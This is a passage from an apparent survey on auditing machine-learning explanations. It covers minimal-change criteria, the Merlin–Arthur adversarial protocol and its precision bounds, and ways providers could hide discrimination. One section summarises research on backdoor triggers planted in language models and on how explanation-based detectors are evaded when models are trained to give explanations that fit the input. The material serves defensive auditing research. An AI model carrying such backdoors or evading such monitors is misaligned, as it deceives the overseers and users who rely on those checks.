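ROPE and CLIME also conflict. ROPE deliberately separates features that normally occur together, which can create impossible applicants that CLIME would exclude. But if district and income always go together, an auditor who wants to know which of them the classifier uses has to test unusual combinations. The auditor should include combinations that are rare but possible, and exclude only those that can't exist.

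### How far the other features can move

Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by looking for the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. For a set S of features, let

ε(S) = the smallest size of a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δ changes only features in S.

If an explanation names the right features, small changes to them should be enough to alter the decision, while it should take large changes to the other features to do the same. A good explanation therefore has a low ε for the features it names and a high ε for the rest.

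Suppose a bank calculates the score 3 · debt − 2 · income, with both in standardised units, and refuses anyone with a positive score. A refused applicant has a score of 6. She would reach the boundary if her debt fell by 2 units or her income rose by 3, with the other unchanged. An explanation that names debt is therefore better than one that names income on both measures, since it takes a smaller change to the named feature to reach the boundary and a larger change to the rest. If the explanation names both, a combined change of about 1.7 units is enough, and no change to the remaining features could alter the decision.

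To find such a set, Hsieh and colleagues add features greedily. Choosing features only by their individual gains would miss those that matter only in combination, so they estimate each feature's average contribution when it is added together with random groups of other features. They compared this method with existing ones on handwritten digits, photos and questions from Yahoo! Answers, averaging each score over 100 random examples. Their method had the best scores on both criteria in all three datasets. On the digits, it scored 98.0 for the unnamed features, where higher is better, compared with 75.5 for SHAP and 64.4 for a random ranking.

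This is unsurprising, because the method optimises these criteria. Its results on two older tests, which replace features with random values, are better evidence. It came first on both tests for the digits and the questions. For the photos, SHAP did better on one test, although Hsieh and colleagues suspect that this reflects patterns that easily disturb the network but mean nothing to people.

Calculating ε(S) exactly is intractable for modern neural networks. Hsieh and colleagues instead use an attack algorithm that searches for a small change, but it may miss an even smaller one. When it does, the unnamed features look less important than they are, and the explanation looks better than it is. Formal verification can provide a lower bound on ε(S), but Hsieh and colleagues found it too slow and often too imprecise.

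The attack also uses the network's gradients, so an auditor who can only query the network would need a different attack. The size of a change to debt or income still depends on how the provider scales those features, so the problem of the two lenders recurs. In this attack, an adversary changes the features' values, whereas in the Merlin–Arthur protocol, an adversary selects which features to show.

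### Whether stated reasons come from the input

Language models can also classify text, for example by sorting posts into "allowed" and "toxic", and can write a reason for each decision. That reason may sound plausible without being what caused the decision. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests whether the reason at least relates to the input, as a way to detect backdoors. These are hidden triggers that make a model choose a particular class. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal them.

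Their first test, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a class and a short summary of its reasons. It then calculates

D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂).

G₁ is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the input, and G₂ is the greatest word overlap between the summary and any one clause of the input. If a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged and the summary is "damaged parcel", D is 0. If the summary is "praises fast delivery", D is close to 1. The auditor runs the test on 256 clean examples and sets a limit for each class so that about 5% of these examples exceed it. New inputs above the limit go to a human reviewer.

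Liu and Zou planted backdoors in two older language models with seven billion parameters. They used four kinds of trigger and five datasets, which made 40 cases across the two models. Without the test, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class at least 98.7% of the time. With the test, the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped review fell below 2% in 37 cases. In one case, on news articles, it was still 50%, although the same kind of trigger was easy to detect in the other model. The test sent no more than 3.7% of harmless inputs to review.

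The test is much weaker if whoever planted the backdoor also trained the model to give explanations that fit the input. For one of the two models on news articles, 69% to 92% of such attacks succeeded and escaped review, even when the limit was set so that 10% of harmless inputs went to a reviewer.

A second test, Unsupported Groundedness, has the model quote its evidence. It then checks whether the model chooses the same class when given only the quotes, the article without the quotes, or only parts of the article. The test reduced the share to between 46% and 63%. Sending 20% of harmless inputs to review reduced it further, but only to between 43% and 51%.

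Liu and Zou distinguish three claims about a reason. They report strong evidence that the reason is grounded in the input, partial evidence that the quoted text supports the class, and no evidence on whether that text caused the decision. An accurate quote can even contain the trigger. The test of whether the quoted text supports the class also relies on the suspect model to judge its own evidence.

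The tests are even less useful for auditing discrimination. A bank's model could reject an applicant because of her ethnicity, while its explanation accurately quotes her low income but falsely gives it as the reason. Groundedness Drift would not detect this because every word of the explanation would come from her application.

### When approximate explanations help

None of these protections makes an explanation a complete account of the model, and critics of post-hoc explanations consider this a fatal flaw. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, disagree. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't describe how the experts reached their judgements. Scientific models can also improve understanding even though they simplify or misrepresent what they describe.

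Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who worked with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when it highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. The highlights made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues also report less favourable evidence, including studies in which explanations increased uncritical reliance on a system or made the person and system perform worse together. They conclude that explanations can help under some conditions, which seems fair. An approximate explanation only has to improve the doctor's decision, and researchers can measure whether it does.

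This defence depends on the doctor and the provider wanting the same thing. The doctor also sees the X-ray, has the training to reject a bad explanation, and may later learn the correct diagnosis. An auditor of a credit model wants to know how the model decides, and often has no independent answer to compare the explanation with.

Errors in explanation methods are also far more serious in an audit when the provider can choose which results to report. Suppose a provider has twenty defensible combinations of method, baseline and sample, and each has a 10% chance of missing the model's reliance on race. A provider that picks one without looking at the results has a 10% chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, a provider that tries all twenty has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of finding at least one that misses it. Real methods often make the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably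 lower, but searching can only improve the provider's chances. The auditor can reduce this advantage by fixing the method and its settings before the provider sees any results, or by running the method herself.

Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining explanations with information about how a system was designed, how its developers tried to avoid bias, and why users should trust them. This is sensible for a hospital that works closely with a developer, but when an auditor distrusts the developer, the information comes from the party whose explanations are in doubt. Bordt and colleagues therefore argue that anyone unwilling to leave the provider this discretion has to prohibit black-box models and require models that people can understand directly.

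## Testing the chosen features with an adversary

A provider can also build a classifier that works only from its explanation. One program, the selector, picks a few features of an input, and a second program classifies the input from those features alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola designed such a pair for text in 2016. The explanation can't omit any feature the classifier used, because the classifier receives only the selected ones. But the features can be worthless as evidence even if the pair is highly accurate.

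### How a selector and a classifier can cheat

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photos of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. The selector sees the whole photo and shows the classifier a patch of sea if there is a boat, or a patch of sky if there is an island. The classifier learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and is right every time.

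The information comes from the selector's choice of patch, not from the patch itself. Suppose there are 100 photos of each kind, and the selector shows sea only for the 100 boat photos. All 200 photos contain sea, so the rule "sea, therefore boat" has a precision of only 50%, even though the pair classifies every photo correctly.

This can happen without the provider intending it, because training rewards accuracy and a private code between the two programs is one way to be accurate. Yu and colleagues pointed out the problem in 2019. Wäldchen and colleagues reproduced it by training a selector and a classifier together on the digits 1 to 5 from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. When the selector could show only a few pixels, the error rate stayed low even though those pixels carried little information about the digit.

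### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The remedy is to add a second selector that tries to mislead the classifier. Chang and colleagues proposed this in 2019, and Wäldchen and colleagues developed it into the Merlin–Arthur classifier. The name comes from a protocol in complexity theory in which Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, tries to convince Arthur of a claim. The classifier consists of three programs:

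- Merlin picks features of the input to lead Arthur to the right class.
- Morgana picks features of the same input to lead Arthur to a wrong class.
- Arthur sees the features, but not who picked them, and answers with a class or with "don't know".

With boats and islands, training should go roughly like this:

1. Merlin and Arthur settle on sea for boats and sky for islands.
2. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a boat photo, and Arthur answers "island".
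3. Arthur can't tell Morgana's sky from Merlin's, so it learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin has to find something else. It switches to parts of the boat or the island, which Morgana can't find in a photo of the other class.

The protocol works because Morgana can show only what is in the input. A classifier can fool LIME and SHAP by behaving differently on artificial inputs, but the protocol resists this because Merlin and Morgana both take their features from real inputs.

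During training, Arthur minimises a weighted sum of two losses. If p is the probability Arthur gives to the right class and q the probability it gives to "don't know", the sum is

(1 − γ) · (−log p, on Merlin's features) + γ · (−log(p + q), on Morgana's features).

A higher γ makes Arthur more cautious. Merlin picks features to reduce the first loss, and Morgana picks features to increase the second. Each can be a neural network trained to pick features or an optimiser that runs a new search for every input.

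Training can be unstable when the programs have opposing aims, but the guarantees below don't require it to reach a perfect result. Earlier work relied on stronger assumptions. Anil and colleagues studied games that settle into a state with no errors, which may not exist if Merlin can show only a few features. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, the theory of Chang and colleagues assumes that features occur independently, which is rarely true of real data.

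### Completeness and soundness

Two figures measure how well the three programs play. Completeness is the share of inputs for which Merlin's features lead Arthur to the right class. Soundness is the share for which Morgana can't lead Arthur to a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success for Arthur. An auditor needs both figures, because the code of sea and sky has a completeness of 100% but a soundness of zero, and the reverse is true of an Arthur that always answers "don't know".

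Completeness is closely related to coverage. Suppose Arthur accepts any rule on a list as evidence that the loan classifier refuses an applicant, and whenever an applicant matches a rule on the list, Merlin shows the features in a matching rule. Completeness for refusals is then the share of refusals that the list covers. Morgana succeeds on every approved applicant who matches a rule on the list.

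| Rules that Arthur accepts as evidence of refusal | Completeness for refusals | Approvals that Morgana can pass off as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8/10 | 0/6 |
| Missed payment; low income and high debt | 10/10 | 0/6 |
| Low income | 6/10 | 2/6 |
| Under 25 | 5/10 | 3/6 |

The last column shows that "under 25" is a bad reason, which coverage alone would not reveal. Completeness depends partly on Merlin's skill, so it falls if Merlin overlooks a rule that an applicant matches, while coverage stays the same.

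To measure both figures, an auditor draws fresh test inputs from each class. The auditor runs Merlin on each input and counts Arthur's correct answers, then runs Morgana on each and counts Arthur's wrong answers. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest treating the system's own past decisions as the correct answers, because the auditor wants to know what led to those decisions, not whether they were wise.

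In complex data such as photos, too few inputs share a feature for an auditor to measure precision directly, but the auditor can measure completeness and soundness without such matches. With 1,000 test inputs from each class, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that every true error rate is at most 4.7 percentage points above the measured one. This margin accounts for random variation in the test sample, but not for the possibility that a Morgana the auditor didn't try could cause more errors.

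### From error rates to precision

Suppose first that Morgana is perfect and finds a misleading feature whenever there is one. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's features don't lead to the right class or if Morgana's lead to the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε_M be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails:

ε_M = min over Arthur of [ max over Morgana of Pr(Arthur fails on x) ].

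The min-max theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues states that one can set aside a share of at most ε_M of the inputs so that, among the rest, every feature Merlin shows has a precision of 1. The proof sets aside exactly the inputs on which Arthur fails. For any remaining photo of a boat, Arthur answers "boat" to the feature Merlin shows from it. No remaining photo of an island can contain the same feature. If one did, Morgana could show that feature and Arthur would again answer "boat", so the island photo would already have been set aside as an input on which he fails.

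It is tempting to conclude that precision is also high across all inputs if ε_M is small, but this isn't true. In a counterexample from the paper, there are 14 pictures in two classes:

- The first class has six pictures with one fish each, all different, and one picture with six fruits.
- The second class has six pictures with one fruit each, and one picture with all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. Morgana can make this strategy fail only for the two crowded pictures, so ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7. But each individual fish appears in one picture of each class, so its precision is 50%, and Merlin's features are as uninformative as sea and sky.

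The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how far a dataset allows this. For a set F of features and one feature z in it, compare two probabilities:

κ(z, F) = Pr[ x contains z, given that x is in the other class and contains something from F ] / Pr[ x contains z, given that x is in Merlin's class and contains something from F ].

Suppose F is the set of all fish and Merlin's class is the first. Six pictures in that class contain fish, and each fish is in only one of them. In the second class, only one picture contains fish, and it contains them all. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by 1/6, or 6. For each input of Merlin's class that contains a feature from F, one takes the highest ratio among those features, then averages over these inputs. κ is the largest such average over all choices of F and class. For the fish and fruit, κ is 6.

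### The bound on average precision

With κ, Wäldchen and colleagues can give a guarantee for all inputs that also holds for an imperfect Morgana:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B).

Average precision is the precision of the feature that Merlin shows, averaged over all inputs. The other terms are as follows:

- ε_c is the completeness error, the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to lead Arthur to the right class. It is measured in the class where this share is larger.
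- ε_s is the soundness error, the share of inputs for which Morgana leads Arthur to the wrong class, again in the worse of the two classes.
- B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate. Look only at inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of some class. α is how often Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by how often Merlin does when it is right. The lower value for the two classes counts.
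- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation.

The large fraction accounts for how often Merlin's features occur in the wrong class. Together, the features that convince Arthur of a class cover at least 1 − ε_c of it. They can't cover much of the other class, or Morgana would find them there and ε_s would be higher. If Morgana finds them only half as often as Merlin does, the share of the other class they cover may be twice ε_s, so ε_s is divided by α. This shows that the features are precise as a set, but a single feature can occur in the other class relatively more often than the set does, by a factor of up to κ on average. The first ε_c allows for inputs on which Merlin fails, where the feature it shows may be useless.

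If both errors are 0.05 and the other three factors are 1, the fraction is 0.05 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05, and the bound is 0.90. With κ = 6, the fraction is 0.30 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.24, and the bound is 0.71. An α of 1/2 has the same effect as doubling κ:

| Both error rates | κ | α | Average precision is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
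| 0.05 | 6 | 1/2 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1 | 0.93 |

With two equally common classes, uninformative features have an average precision of 0.5, so the bound guarantees nothing at error rates of 5% once κ reaches 16. Sampling error also weakens the bound. If an auditor measures 5% for both errors on 1,000 inputs per class, each true rate could be 9.7%, which lowers the bound for κ = 1 from 0.90 to 0.81.

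When one class is nine times as common as the other, the bound for κ = 1 is still about 0.90, but even features that carry no information have an average precision of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

An average precision of 0.90 also allows some bad features, since it guarantees only that at least half of the inputs get a feature with a precision of 0.80 or more. Wäldchen and colleagues also express the guarantee as mutual information, which is how much a feature reduces the uncertainty about the class. With equally common classes, the uncertainty starts at one bit. A precision of 0.90 guarantees an average reduction of at least 0.53 bits, but a precision of 0.71 guarantees only 0.13.

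The bound can be loose. In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7 and the bound is 0.36, below the true precision of 0.5. But the gap shrinks as the number of fish and fruits grows, so no formula that uses only these quantities can do better in general.

Changing the rules of the game doesn't eliminate κ. Yu and colleagues had proposed giving a second classifier the features that the selector leaves out. This classifier should then be unable to identify the class. In the fish and fruit example, removing the fish from a picture of one fish leaves no evidence of the class, so the uninformative features also pass this test. In debate, another design, Arthur receives Merlin's and Morgana's features together. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which this Arthur is always right although no single feature is informative, because it can identify the input from the two features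 combined.

### Hiding discrimination by sex

To test whether a provider could conceal discrimination in this protocol, Wäldchen and colleagues simulated an employer who accepts only men. They trained the three programs to tell men from women in US census records, with sex among the eleven features. Merlin could show one feature per person. To make Merlin hide the real reason, they added a penalty for showing the sex feature to its loss. They had already removed marital status and family relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex.

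| Soundness required | Penalty for showing sex | What Merlin shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates successfully, and openly |
| None | 3.5 | Education for men, weekly working hours for women | Arthur still discriminates, but Morgana can fool it by swapping the two |
| At least 90% | 3.5 | Sex, despite the penalty | Arthur discriminates openly |
| At least 90% | 10 | Other features | Arthur is right about only 45% of people |

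The second row shows the sea and sky code again. Everyone has an education and working hours, so neither feature needs to contain much information about sex, and an applicant would see only an innocent reason. Once Arthur had to be sound, Merlin could hide sex only by giving up accuracy.

Wäldchen and colleagues call 45% close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. This seems too optimistic, because Arthur can also answer "don't know". With a soundness of 90%, it should rarely give a wrong answer, so most of the other 55% are probably abstentions. Arthur may still recognise the sex of nearly half the applicants, but only from features that really indicate sex, and an auditor can see those features.

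Ordinary explanations offered no such protection. The researchers trained normal networks on the same task and explained them with six common attribution methods. A network with access to information about sex was right 100% of the time, and sex was prominent in all six explanations. A network without that information was right 75% of the time. They then trained one network per method to use sex while keeping its attribution low. Each was right more than 98% of the time, but sex was not prominent in any of the explanations.

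Merlin did better when the researchers put marital status and relationship back. With high soundness and the penalty of 10, it avoided showing the sex feature and Arthur still classified 71% of people correctly, mostly because of the relationship feature, whose values include "husband" and "wife". This is consistent with the theory, since the relationship feature is informative. An auditor therefore has to check the features Merlin shows for proxies that stand in for protected features, as well as for the protected features themselves. The protocol can't determine whether using a proxy is acceptable.

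### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

The bound is useful only if κ and α are close enough to 1. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where the images are simple enough that several can share the same few pixels. They trained Arthur to tell 2 from 4, and 6 from 9, and varied the number of pixels that Merlin could show. They estimated the precision of Merlin's features directly by finding all other images that contained the same pixels. For example, 13 images shared one feature that Merlin had picked from a 4, and all were 4s.

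The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup, as expected if neither κ nor α has much effect. It was close to the measured value for larger features but fell far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up classifying one of the two digits, and the bound depends on the worse class. It was also too pessimistic when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin had to rely on what it had learned from the training images, while Morgana could search each test image separately.

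This evidence is encouraging but limited. κ could still be large, even though these Merlins didn't exploit it. MNIST is also among the simplest image datasets, and Wäldchen and colleagues say the assumption needs testing on more datasets.

### How hard it is to exploit κ

Nobody can yet calculate κ for complex data, but it can't exceed the largest number of features in any one input. In the census experiment, where Merlin shows one column of a table at a time, that limit is only 11, but this is still too high for a useful guarantee at a soundness of 90%. For images, the limit is roughly the number of pixels if Merlin may show square patches of a fixed size, and exponential in that number if Merlin may show any set of pixels.

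Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, therefore asks whether a dishonest provider could find features that exploit κ, if any exist. In his version, Merlin and Arthur cooperate to minimize the average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above fixed levels. He proves that finding the best such deception is NP-hard.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Given a network of people and their friendships, find the k people with the most friendships among them. Wäldchen translates this into a dataset as follows:

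1. Each person becomes an input outside the class, and each friendship becomes two inputs inside it.
2. The two inputs for a friendship share an honest feature that occurs nowhere else, so its precision is 1.
3. They also share a deceptive feature that occurs in the inputs of the two friends as well. It occurs in two inputs of each class, so its precision is 1/2.
4. The completeness requirement is so strict that Arthur has to accept everything Merlin shows. The soundness requirement lets Morgana succeed on at most k of the people.

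Merlin therefore has to use the deceptive feature for as many friendships as possible while involving only k people. Doing this perfectly would solve the original problem.

A provider might be satisfied with a good deception instead of the best one. Wäldchen shows that finding one is also hard, assuming the unproven Dense-vs-Random conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect an unusually dense group hidden in a large random network. In that case, for m features, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a loss of precision within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible loss. If the provider instead fixes the precision and tries to minimise the soundness error to avoid detection, the factor is about m^(1/4), under a stronger conjecture.

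These factors are modest. With a million features, m^(1/8) is about 5.6. If the best deception lowers precision from 1 to 0.5, one 5.6 times less effective still lowers it to about 0.91.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers only the worst case. It rules out an efficient algorithm that works for every dataset, but particular datasets can be easy. In the fish and fruit example, "show a fish for the first class" requires no search. Wäldchen points out that learning to classify is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely train good classifiers. A result about typical datasets would be more reassuring but would require knowing how features are distributed in them. Wäldchen still argues that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

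A dishonest provider also faces a practical obstacle, because the code Merlin and Arthur learn on training data must also work on inputs they have never seen. A code that depends on peculiarities of the training images would lower completeness on the test. This protects the auditor only if she chooses the test inputs herself.

### What the auditor needs

Wäldchen and colleagues propose that a regulator could require commercial classifiers, such as those used for hiring, to reach set levels of completeness and soundness. The auditor would bring her own Morgana, since a provider's Morgana might be deliberately weak. If Arthur passed, she would inspect Merlin's features for protected attributes and their stand-ins. She would need to query Arthur with selected features instead of complete inputs, and she would need some assurance that the provider uses the same Arthur for its real decisions.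 A cryptographic commitment like the one in *ExpProof* might provide that assurance.

For small tables, her Morgana can be perfect, because it can try every set of features. The census data originally have 14 features, so there are 3,432 ways to choose seven. Trying them all for each of 1,000 people would take about 3.4 million queries, which is feasible for a fast classifier. She could then be sure she hadn't missed a misleading set, and α would not reduce the bound.

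An exhaustive search is impossible for large images, so the result depends on whether Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding features. In an extreme example from Wäldchen and colleagues, images in the first class have only k bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a counterpart in the second class that contains the same k pixels among many other bright ones. Arthur accepts k pixels that add up to s as proof of the first class, and any k + 1 bright pixels as proof of the second. For a first-class image, Merlin can show all k bright pixels. To mislead Arthur about a second-class image, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s among all its bright pixels, which is an NP-hard problem. Soundness would therefore look excellent, even though the features for the first class occur just as often in the second.

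Wäldchen and colleagues expect that the rest of the image rarely makes this much difference, and that α will be large enough if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. But an auditor may not know how powerful the provider's Merlin is, or have the computing power to match it. In the MNIST experiments, a Morgana network was also hard to train against an Arthur it couldn't fool, and its training could break down. An optimiser that searched each image separately could find a new weakness immediately. An auditor who relies on a badly trained network could therefore wrongly conclude that Arthur is sound.

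The protocol also doesn't help with an existing black box, because the provider has to train Arthur to classify from a few features and to abstain. Wäldchen and colleagues concede that ordinary classifiers may be more accurate or easier to train. Their theorems cover only two classes and assume that every input has one correct class. When the task is to predict income from the census data, 0.6% of the records violate this assumption because people with identical features have different incomes.

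### From pixels to concepts

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, extend the protocol to larger images and many classes. A separate model first turns each image into scores for a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana then choose among the concepts instead of the pixels. For photos, the list has 10,000 words and phrases. The scores come from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, and Merlin may show 32 of them. The researchers compared this with a version that shows pixels and with ResNet-50, an ordinary image network that sees the whole photo. All figures are percentages:

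| Dataset | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness | ResNet-50: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes) | 35.1 | 99.7 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 42.6 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 65.8 |

The pixel version shows that soundness means little by itself. On CIFAR-100, Morgana almost never misled Arthur, but Merlin could lead Arthur to the right class for only 15% of the images. This may be partly because Merlin could show only 32 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and about 2% on the other two datasets.

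With concepts, completeness is much higher and exceeds the accuracy of ResNet-50 on two datasets. This doesn't show that the protocol improves accuracy, because CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images. A fairer comparison is with simpler classifiers that use similar concept scores. A plain weighted sum of such scores reached 68.6% on ImageNet-1k, slightly more than the Merlin–Arthur version, but only 58.8% on COCOLogic.

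The soundness figures don't guarantee precision. Turan and colleagues measured them against the Morgana they had trained, not the strongest possible one, and they say that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data. They suggest that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an image. This would follow if Merlin showed one concept at a time, but it shows sets of concepts, and an image contains far more sets than concepts. They also treat each class as a separate yes/no problem. With 1,000 equally common classes, an empty feature would have an average precision of 99.8% on such a problem, so a bound of 99% would not guarantee that a feature is informative.

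Precision can't be measured directly either, because Arthur receives the exact scores, and two photos almost never have the same ones. Turan and colleagues therefore present the theory as a motivation for their method, not as a certificate. An explanation that lists "coffee" and "mug" is also only as good as CLIP's scores for those words, and the protocol doesn't test how CLIP arrives at them.

An adversary also does not remove misleading patterns that run through all the data. Turan and colleagues trained classifiers on computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant detail, such as the colour grey, revealed the class, and tested them on scenes without this shortcut. With three classes, the accuracy of the Merlin–Arthur version fell from 99.4% to 94.2%. A similar classifier without the game did slightly better, at 95.0%. When 1% of the training and validation scenes lacked the shortcut,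 the Merlin–Arthur version reached 97.1% and the other classifier 94.8%.

Morgana needs those few scenes because it can show only what the data contain. If grey cubes occur in only one class, Morgana cannot show one from a scene in another class, so Arthur can safely treat them as proof. Wäldchen and colleagues use this limit to diagnose problems in the data. They prove that if completeness and soundness are high, and κ and α are favourable, most of Merlin's features are either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the test data. In one well-known set of photos, for example, water is a reliable sign of a boat, though in the real world it is not. An auditor who finds Merlin showing water for boats therefore has reason to look for photos of water without boats and run the test again.
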